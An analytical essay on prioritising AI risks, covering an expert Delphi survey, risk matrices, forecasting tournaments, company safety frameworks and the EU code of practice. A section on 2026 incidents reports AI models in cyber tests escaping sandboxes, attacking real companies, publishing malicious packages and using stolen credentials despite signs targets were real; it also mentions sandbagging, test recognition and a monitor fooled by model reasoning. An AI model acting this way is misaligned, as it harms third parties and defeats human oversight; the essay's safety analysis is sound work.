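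The panel's sector ratings are another reason not to rely on a single ranking. For each risk, experts rated the vulnerability of 14 economic sectors from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). They rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable overall. Health care had a median rating of 4 for overreliance, loss of privacy and discrimination. A hospital that worked down the general list by severity would reach overreliance almost last, even though the panel considered health care highly vulnerable to it.

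Experts also rated seven groups, from AI developers to the general public, on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for dealing with it. Users and the public received 4 or 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk, but the public mostly received 2 or 3 for responsibility. The experts held developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern it, such as regulators, most responsible. One panellist objected to the question, writing that holding regulators responsible for AI fraud was like holding judges responsible for crime. The responsibility score combined a group's duty to act, its ability to act and its contribution to the harm, so two experts could give the same regulator a 2 and a 5 without disagreeing about any fact.

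### How the scale and the threshold affect the order

A risk can have the higher expected severity and a far lower expected loss. Risk A is certain to do substantial harm. Risk B will probably do almost none, but has a one-in-five chance of being catastrophic. If the harm is financial, the study's own thresholds give:

| Risk | Probabilities | Expected severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
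| A | 100% substantial | 3.0 | At most $100 million |
| B | 60% negligible, 20% minor, 20% catastrophic | 2.0 | At least $20 billion |

A ranks first by expected severity, but B's expected loss is at least 200 times as large. This is because the severity score rises by one from each level to the next, while the monetary loss grows roughly a hundredfold (and by even more at the step to "catastrophic"). If an expert moves one of the 100 points from "negligible" to "substantial", expected severity rises by 0.02 and the expected loss rises by at most $1 million. Moving one point from "substantial" to "catastrophic" also raises expected severity by 0.02, but it raises the expected loss by about $1 billion or more.

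Averaging the levels is a little like averaging the number of zeros in the loss. It estimates the expected loss poorly, but it has an advantage when the probabilities are uncertain. If the risks were ranked by expected loss in dollars, their order would depend almost entirely on the chance of catastrophe, which was where the panel disagreed most sharply. It would also depend on the assumed size of the catastrophe. The top level runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, so the expected loss from risk B could be $20 billion or $2 trillion. Averaging the levels keeps one uncertain number from determining the order, but it gives almost no weight to the outcomes that people fear most. Publishing the whole distribution, as Saeri and colleagues did, lets readers choose their own measure. The project's website, described in MIT's *Severity & Concern*, has a chart that sorts the risks by catastrophic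 share by default, whereas the paper leads with mean severity.

The scale also implies a dollar value for each death, and that value changes from level to level. The top of "substantial" equates 99 deaths with $100 million, or about $1 million per death. The top of "severe" equates a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. The value is $100,000 per death at the bottom of "catastrophic". Nobody chose these values deliberately, but they affect the ranking whenever one risk mainly threatens lives and another mainly threatens money. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

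The threshold for catastrophe matters as well. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after testing the survey on six experts, partly because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage a year. Take two invented risks:

| Risk | Chance of losing over $10 billion | Chance of losing over $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | 60% | 5% |
| Engineered virus | 10% | 9% |

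Fraud ranks first by a wide margin with the lower threshold and second with the higher one. Raising the threshold also left a gap in the scale, since "severe" still ended at $10 billion. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to choose, and one panellist complained about this. Another level would have closed the gap, but the researchers thought it would make the survey more tiring without adding much precision.

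### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a *risk matrix* instead of calculating an average. This is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each risk goes in a cell, whose colour shows its priority, typically green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. A matrix takes minutes to fill in, and a board can read it at a glance. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that such grids have faults that even careful users cannot avoid.

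The basic problem is that the cells have straight edges. For example, a green cell might cover likelihoods below 50%, with a yellow cell starting at 50%, both for losses of up to $500 million. A risk with a 49% chance of losing $500 million would be green, with an expected loss of $245 million, while a risk with a 51% chance of losing $10 million would be yellow, with an expected loss of about $5 million. Moving the edge doesn't help, because expected loss would still vary along it.

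Cox then worked out what a matrix must look like to meet a modest standard, that every red risk should have a higher expected loss than every green one. Red and green cells can't share an edge, because two risks on either side of it can be almost identical. Red also can't appear in the lowest band of likelihood or severity if that band starts at zero, because it then includes risks with almost no expected loss. A matrix that colours "very unlikely but catastrophic" red, as a cautious official might want, therefore fails the standard.

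The faults are worst when the likeliest risks are the least severe. Suppose a matrix has four cells, with the dividing lines at a 50% likelihood and a loss of $500 million. Risks below both lines are low priority, and risks above exactly one of them are medium:

| Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $100 million | $65 million | Medium |
| 45% | $300 million | $135 million | Low |
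| 30% | $450 million | $135 million | Low |
| 15% | $600 million | $90 million | Medium |

Both medium risks have a lower expected loss than both low ones. In all four rows the likelihood and the loss in billions add up to 0.75, and the ranking is reversed in the same way for all risks that fit this pattern. Someone who funded the medium risks first would do worse than someone who chose by tossing a coin. Risks from AI probably follow a loosely similar pattern, with the more likely harms being less severe, since scams happen every day and nobody has yet seen AI cause a million deaths. A real matrix with more cells would still produce ranking errors, though fewer and smaller ones.

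Multiplying the band numbers can also give very different risks the same score. On a five-by-five grid, a catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a near-certain but negligible harm scores 5 × 1 = 5. If the lowest likelihood means about 1%, the study's thresholds put the expected loss at $1 billion or more for the catastrophe and under $10,000 for the negligible harm.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* chart has a related weakness. It plots expected severity against the chance of at least substantial harm, with a note that risks in the upper right-hand quarter require immediate attention. Risk A from the earlier example would be at 3.0 and 100%, and risk B at 2.0 and 20%, so A would look far more urgent. Both axes also come from the same five probabilities, so a point far to the right will usually be near the top as well. The second axis therefore adds less information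 than it would if people judged likelihood and severity separately.

### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, participants estimate the probabilities of precisely worded events and are rewarded for accuracy. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes one that the institute held on existential and catastrophic risks over four months in 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. The organisers also rewarded participants for giving reasons that persuaded others.

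According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, domain experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.4%. Saeri and colleagues quote only the 3% in their introduction, though they later note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

Discussion doesn't seem to close the gap. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the nearer events that would most change their minds, but neither moved much towards the other. This makes it unlikely that the sceptics simply hadn't heard the arguments.

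Superforecasters have a record that others can check, but it comes from questions that were soon answered, and there is no record of predicting technology that could end civilisation. Experts know the technology, but they are more likely than other people to have chosen their field because it worried them. Saeri and colleagues used experts because they thought that distinguishing between 24 technical risks required specialist knowledge. That is a better reason to trust the experts' ranking than their percentages, since a panel that overestimates every probability by a factor of two can still rank the risks correctly.

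Astral Codex Ten points out that if humanity reaches 2100, its survival will provide very little evidence about whether 3% or the superforecasters' 0.4% was the better forecast. Someone who starts out trusting both groups equally should then put the probability that the superforecasters were right at 0.996 / (0.996 + 0.97), or 50.7%.

The Delphi panel's probabilities for 2030 are far higher than the tournament's, but the two may or may not conflict, because they define catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 0.01% to 0.35% from forecasting tournaments, compared with the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. A catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths in the tournament they compare with, but only one million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, for the panel. As a rough illustration, if a disaster ten times as deadly is a tenth as likely, a threshold 800 times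 higher divides the probability by 800. That turns 21.5% into 0.027%, well within the tournament range. If a disaster a hundred times as deadly is a tenth as likely, the result is about 0.76%, and the panel looks more pessimistic than the forecasters. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". For an estimate of about 20%, that would include forecasts as low as 2%. The question they cite, on the platform Metaculus, also uses different thresholds from the study's. It counts events that cause 1,000 deaths (a thousandth of the study's threshold) or a loss of $200 billion (twice the study's).

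### Objections to the high probabilities

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, perhaps partly because some of them thought the $100 billion threshold had already been crossed. The question didn't say whether that meant losses from one disaster or total losses over the five years. In comments on discrimination, false information, cyberattacks and fraud, experts treated it as $20 billion a year, and some wrote that AI scams or AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost more than that.

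On this reading, a catastrophe need not be dramatic. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would total about $105 billion, even with no growth and counting only crimes reported to the FBI. One panellist pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 each losing a year of work would also count as catastrophic, even if AI had made most people better off.

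A few such answers can raise an average considerably. As a hypothetical example, if 10 of the 84 raters for weapons and cyberattacks had put all their points on "catastrophic" because they thought the threshold had been passed, and the other 74 had averaged 10%, the mean would be 20.7%, almost the published figure. The study's data are public, so anyone can check how the answers were spread, but publishing a median beside each mean would have made that easier to see.

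Vasco Grilo raised a different objection in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), which announced the results. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, AI may not have made the world more dangerous, and experts may associate it with every danger because it is becoming part of everything.

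The panel had raised the same problem. One member asked whether to count all the harm from a system or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI, and gave a medical example. Doctors use a statistical formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups, so patients in those groups miss out on transplants, and some die. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance wouldn't cover. The formula could cause dozens of deaths and still be better than what would replace it.

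Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this comparison, so we can't use their figures to answer Grilo. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer by asking experts to forecast cybercrime losses under slow and under rapid AI progress. The experts predicted losses about 52% higher by 2031 with rapid progress. By that estimate, about a third of the losses in the rapid scenario (0.52 / 1.52) would be due to the faster progress. This estimate covers only one kind of harm, but it separates AI's contribution from crime that would have happened anyway.

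The choice of experts may also have raised the figures. Some volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may worry more than other experts. Because people scored their own specialities, different panels scored different risks. The 34 people who scored environmental harm and the 120 who scored dangerous capabilities may each have been unusually worried about their own subject. If every panel exaggerated equally, the ranking would stay the same, but nobody has tested whether they did. Of the experts whose region was known, 79% were from North America or Europe.

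A scale can work badly for a risk it doesn't fit, as it did for AI welfare. The instructions told experts to adapt the column on human rights to AI systems, and several experts said their scores reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the result out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores to mean that the subject is unimportant.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that most established frameworks for governing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Neil Thompson, the study's senior author, compared AI with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The comparison is strong if the experts were thinking of a million deaths but much weaker if many of them were thinking of $100 billion in fraud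 spread across the world over five years, and the scores don't show which they meant. The paper itself calls 10% a reference level for comparing the risks and notes that small changes to the scale could push some of them across it.

Adding the risks together would also be a mistake. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If a single event accounted for all 18, such as an AI-assisted attack that also counted as a failure of governance, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and MIT Sloan's announcement warns against calculating one because the categories overlap.

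The experts finished scoring in November 2025. Axios reported their results eight months later, in the week after news that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The same experts might score the risks differently now, and Saeri and colleagues recommend repeating such surveys as AI systems become more capable.

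## Choosing between a broad inventory and a few threat models

The Delphi panel's mean severity rating for weapons and cyberattacks was 3.49, which is little help in deciding whether to release a model. A threat model is much more useful for that decision, but it covers only one harm and takes far more work than an inventory entry. The leading AI companies have mostly chosen to write a few threat models and handle other risks under separate policies.

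### Turning one entry into a threat model

Take the entry "AI-assisted cyberattack". The version below invents the attacker and the route, but its thresholds and responses come from the cybersecurity part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group with money but few skilled programmers |
| Capability | A model that finds and exploits software flaws without a person guiding each step |
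| Path | The group gets past the model's refusals, finds a flaw in software that many hospitals and power companies use, and attacks faster than they can repair it |
| Loss | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Warning sign | In an isolated test network, the model breaks into a reasonably well-defended system from start to finish on its own |
| Response | The developer adds safeguards against misuse before release and protects the model from theft. If the model can break into many well-protected critical systems, development stops until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

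Some evidence supports the first two rows. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attempts over the following months to use its Claude models for cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and other harms. The loss in the fourth row is still hypothetical.

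A developer with only the inventory entry might ask whether an AI model can help with cyberattacks. Any good model can, because it can explain a published software flaw, but a textbook can do that too. The threat model leads to narrower questions: whether the AI model can complete an attack alone, whether outsiders can get round the released version's refusals, and how quickly monitors notice the people who succeed. OpenAI tests dangerous capabilities on a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, because a determined attacker might get round the refusals.

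The answers can also be combined. Suppose 50 groups a year try to use a model this way, 10% of them get past its refusals, monitors miss 20% of those, and 10% of the groups still active go on to cause severe harm. The expected number of severe attacks is

50 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year, or one a decade.

If the company improves its monitors so that they miss only 5%, the figure falls to one attack in 40 years, and the company can compare that gain with the monitors' price. However, the calculation depends on accurate inputs. The groups that get past the refusals are probably the most skilful, so monitors might miss 60% of them even if they would miss only 20% of average attackers, which would mean an attack about every three years.

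### The cost of acting on a warning sign

OpenAI has had to respond to a warning sign of this kind. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It was already dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face by some of its other models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of what it took to respond to the two events. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that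 it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The warning sign worked, because it prompted action before release, but the planned response was incomplete. In April 2025 OpenAI had promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and had expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, and that most of it dated from 2023. OpenAI paused many uses of Astra but let some training continue under new controls. This kept the 2025 promise only if those controls count as the safeguards OpenAI had said it would specify.

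### OpenAI's five criteria

Twelve AI developers had published safety policies of this kind when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Capability thresholds are one of the elements they share. Few companies explain their choice of risks as fully as OpenAI, which drew partly on Meta's framework for its criteria. It tracks a capability closely only if the resulting risk meets all five:

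- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- *Net new*: without frontier AI, nobody could cause the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. The comparison includes the scale, the cost and the type of attacker.
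- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

Cybersecurity passes and persuasion fails. OpenAI did not publish an assessment of persuasion against each criterion, so the last column is a reconstruction:

| Criterion | AI-run cyberattack | AI-run political persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, by the path described above | Yes, through messages tailored to each voter |
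| Measurable | Yes, on isolated test networks | Partly. Experiments can detect a changed opinion but not a changed government |
| Severe | Yes, if it disables hospitals or power supplies | Doubtful. Bad governments can kill thousands, but few people could trace the deaths to a model |
| Net new | Yes, for groups without skilled staff | Doubtful. Campaigns could already pay people to write propaganda in 2021 |
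| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, patients and customers suffer at once | Mostly no. Opinions shift slowly, and voters can change their minds again |

The last column would look different for another threat model. In 2021 nobody had the means to hold a long private conversation with every voter in a country, so persuasion on that scale might well be net new. If a candidate won that way and then abolished elections, the harm might also be irremediable. Similarly, cybersecurity would fail the severity test if the threat model were a gang stealing credit card numbers. The criteria apply to the particular threat model a company chooses for each risk, so a company that chooses a mild one can drop the risk without breaking its own rules.

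OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk category. When OpenAI removed it in 2025, it wrote that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks did not fit its criteria. OpenAI said it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the revised framework for its clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Others criticised it, including Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI. The company had also given up its promise not to release any model above "medium risk".

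OpenAI (2026) restored manipulation to its list of risks in the legal framework it published in May. The framework sets capability levels for the other risks but not for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks is better handled by watching how people use a released model than by testing it beforehand. The legal framework also has a much lower threshold for severe harm than OpenAI's own framework. It counts a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a cyberattack that killed 200 people would qualify under the legal framework but not under OpenAI's own.

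### Three companies' lists

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from a wide range of risks, including the company's internal taxonomies and outside research, and narrows them to the areas where severe harm seems most likely. For each area, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works back to the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no such account of its selection, although the company promises to state its criteria in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. The three frameworks compare as follows:

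| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025, rewrite announced August 2026 | July 2026 | April 2026 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research, because full study needs classified information | No threshold | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Tracked |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
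| AI that undermines human control | Under research | Tracked | Tracked |
| Manipulation | Removed, as outside the criteria | No threshold | Tracked, but "exploratory" |
| Reason for the selection | Five criteria | Catastrophic risks the company prioritises most | Areas where early research suggests severe harm is most likely |

Only two of the six risks are tracked by all three companies. Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is surprising, given the attack it reported in 2025, but the company tests its models' cyber abilities before release and uses filters to block attacks. A risk's absence from one of these frameworks is therefore poor evidence that the company ignores it, though it does mean the company hasn't said in advance, in that document, what level of capability would require stronger protection.

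Even where the companies agree on a risk, they set different thresholds for it. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI that improves AI is met if models make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain this for several months. Anthropic's is met if the pace of progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Both companies have an alternative test based on AI replacing their researchers. If AI progress became three times as fast, Anthropic would probably have to declare its threshold crossed, while OpenAI's speed threshold could still be unmet. Google DeepMind's lower threshold requires progress to accelerate "substantially", without a number.

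The lists change often, so anyone comparing the frameworks has to check their dates first. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and Google DeepMind has issued four since May 2024.

### Coverage against depth

The companies defend short lists as a way to concentrate effort. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest measures. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused and covers its other obligations in separate documents.

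A simple calculation shows when they would be right. Suppose a company has 240 weeks of staff time for testing, and every 20 weeks spent on a risk halves the chance of missing a dangerous capability. After *w* weeks, the chance of finding it is

1 − 0.5^(*w*/20).

If the company divides its time equally among the MIT repository's 24 subdomains, each gets ten weeks, and the chance of finding a danger is 29% whichever subdomain it is in. If the company picks only three subdomains, each gets 80 weeks, and the chance is 94% for a danger in one of those three and zero for a danger in the other 21. The short list is more likely to find the danger if there is more than about a 31% chance (0.29 / 0.94) that it is in one of the chosen three.

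If each risk also needs ten weeks of preparation before anyone can run a test, the company that covers all 24 spends its whole budget on preparation and finds nothing, while the company that covers three still has a 91% chance of finding a danger in its chosen areas. This is the best argument for short lists. The assumption about preparation is realistic, because OpenAI's tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the idea to the weapon's release, and specialists have to write them. Some tests also require laboratory work.

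A longer list would also involve more promises to hold back a model. Anthropic used to commit to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A company that struggles to keep unconditional promises about a few risks is unlikely to make them for 24 risks.

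Inventories are still worth reading after an organization has chosen a few threat models. The case for concentrating on three risks depends on having picked the right ones, and the easiest way to check is to compare them regularly with a list that somebody else compiled. OpenAI's "research categories" are a useful halfway stage between a broad inventory and its three tracked risks. They include models that deliberately do badly in tests and models that can survive and copy themselves without help. OpenAI does not yet test for these as systematically as for its tracked risks, but it commits to developing threat models and ways to measure them.

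### Risks that are important but hard to measure

Whether a risk gets a threshold can depend on whether it can be measured, regardless of how bad it would be. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research list mainly because nobody can study their development fully without classified information. It also noted that anyone trying to build a bomb faces large physical barriers, such as getting fissile material. Only this second reason concerns how likely the harm is, since the first concerns what OpenAI can test.

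Anthropic made a similar choice within one of its four thresholds, which covers AI that automates research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess". Its more persuasive reason is that faster AI research could bring all the other threats closer.

There is a good argument for requiring that risks be measurable. If nobody can test whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company can keep saying that it hasn't, and outsiders will find it hard to object. A vague threshold could be worse than none if it reassures people. But requiring measurement can also keep a risk off the list for years, because companies build tests mostly for the risks they already track. If OpenAI spends enough on its research categories, they could produce tests for risks it doesn't yet track.

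Measurement also gets harder as models become more capable. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test, so a risk that meets the criterion today could fail it later.

### Harms that build up slowly

Some risks are hard to measure because no single event or model causes them. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* existential risk. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk grows out of many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. These harms weaken institutions and worsen one another until a shock that a healthier society could have survived causes irreversible collapse.

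A list that assesses each harm separately will tend to miss their combined effect. If ten kinds of AI harm each cost $50 billion a year, they cost $500 billion together, but none of them alone would reach OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Adding up the costs also leaves out interactions between harms. For example, a cyberattack on a water system would do more damage in a country where most people had stopped believing official warnings.

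*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how humanity could gradually lose its influence without any AI system rebelling. Governments and businesses serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can replace people in these roles, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens' consent. Citizens with less economic power would then find it harder to defend themselves through politics, and their loss of influence could become permanent.

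OpenAI's fifth criterion wouldn't necessarily exclude this risk, since a harm can qualify by being either instantaneous or irremediable. The obstacle would be measurability, because no test of one model before release can show whether people will have any influence in thirty years. The warning signs might be the share of national income that goes to workers, or the share of tax that comes from wages. Statistical offices already collect such figures, so a government is better placed than a company to watch for this risk.

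Slow harms leave time to respond. Google DeepMind uses this argument to recommend only moderate protection against theft for highly manipulative models, citing the "lower velocity" of the harm and the possibility of social defences. This is reasonable as long as the defences hold, but Kasirzadeh is concerned that the smaller harms would damage them too, and Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose the means to respond before they agreed that they needed to. Both arguments describe how a catastrophe could happen but offer much less evidence of how likely it is. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on AI replacing human labour very widely, and on voters failing to stop the process while they still can.

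### The 2026 incidents

Several AI models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, and the cases don't clearly belong to any one category. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases it found. Anthropic later found a fourth and searched about 481 million transcripts, but found no others as serious.

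All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, where a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. It then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

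At least three headings in a typical inventory could cover these events:

| Heading | Reason to use it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Models entered real systems and took credentials | No criminal used them, and nobody wanted real targets attacked |
| Operational failure | The connection was open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed | A similar incident occurred when testers had opened the connection on purpose |
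| Misalignment | Models disregarded evidence that their targets were real | They pursued the assigned task and did not hide what they did |

In July, Anthropic considered the three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and thought the models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it changed its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning in which models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anyone counting incidents by category would have had to reclassify all three within weeks, although the events were the same.

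The change followed experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and altered the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop looked less reassuring after the reruns, because it kept attacking in most of them. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The UK AI Security Institute reported the incident with a deliberately open connection, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions. That incident is further evidence that fixing the configuration would not be enough.

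Anthropic had not tested for any of this before release. It had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. Its framework was little help, because its threshold for misaligned AI concerns sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely, and these incidents were far less serious. A broad inventory would have listed all the component risks, including cyberattacks, unreliable systems, AI pursuing the wrong goals and poor governance, but under separate headings, so someone would still have had to think of combining them. The MIT repository's 24 subdomains form 276 pairs (24 × 23 / 2). That is far too many for full threat models, but a group of specialists could go through them in a few days and pick out the worrying ones.

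Anthropic has since added the kind of exercise that its tests lacked. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. One type of monitor would have missed the original Mythos 5 incident because it accepted, from the model's reasoning, that the target was simulated.

OpenAI had come closer to foreseeing its own incident. In its 2025 threat model for cybersecurity, the company warned that a model able to bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. Yet OpenAI acknowledged that in the summer of 2026 its monitoring still didn't cover every run, in training or elsewhere, in which models used tools.

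## How governments write risk lists and what follows from them

A company can drop a risk from its own list whenever it likes, but it has less freedom once a government has named the risk in a law or an official code. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, and a code of practice spells out how. Signing the code is voluntary and doesn't prove that a company is obeying the Act, but the European Commission has promised to be more lenient with signatories when it considers fines.

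Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission, and nearly 1,000 companies, campaign groups and other participants took part, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre. The experts published three drafts and a final text within eight months. The list of risks changed each time, so the drafts show unusually clearly how an official list gets shorter.

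### The European list in four versions

The first draft, dated 14 November 2024, listed six risks for signatories to treat as systemic: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; the use of AI to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Signatories could add others, such as large-scale violations of privacy. The draft left open what to do about AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented.

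CDT Europe (2024), a civil society organisation in Brussels, objected early on that developers might read the list as a ranking, with cyber offence at the top and discrimination at the bottom. It thought this order was backwards, because researchers had documented bias in existing models but had little evidence that AI added much to the danger of cyberattacks or weapons. It asked the drafters either to put the best-evidenced risks first or to state that the order was random. Its argument about cyberattacks is now out of date, since Anthropic reported an attack run mostly by AI in 2025 and several companies' models broke into real systems in 2026.

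European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the next version to 19 December. It had five mandatory risks, because the drafters had moved automated AI research under loss of human oversight. They also added a second tier of "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy, sexual abuse images and major accidents. The third draft followed on 11 March 2025 and moved discrimination into the second tier, with a new heading that made it sound more optional still. The final text, of 10 July, kept the remaining four mandatory risks but changed the treatment of everything else:

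| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Developer must consider it |
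| Privacy | Optional | Developer must consider it | Optional | Developer must consider it |
| Sexual abuse images | Undecided | Developer must consider them | Optional | Developer must consider them |

### Why discrimination came off the list

The dispute was about a phrase in the AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the European market and be able to spread widely. In the third draft, the drafters took the phrase to mean that a risk must come from what the most advanced models can do. On this reading, expert help with designing a pathogen is specific to advanced models, but discrimination isn't, because a simple hiring program can also discriminate. The drafters added that the risks they had moved were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act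 or other laws".

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) rejects both arguments. The Act's other rules mostly apply to companies that build products on top of a model. For example, a recruitment firm that builds a tool for screening job applications on another company's model has to reduce risks as far as it reasonably can through the tool's design. But it can't retrain the model if the model is the source of any bias. The Digital Services Act, which the drafters also cited, requires risk assessments from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it doesn't cover a developer that runs neither.

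CDT also cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that finding holds, at least one kind of discrimination gets worse as models become more capable, which is a good counterexample to the claim that bias has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. But a finding about one dialect doesn't show that discrimination in general increases with scale.

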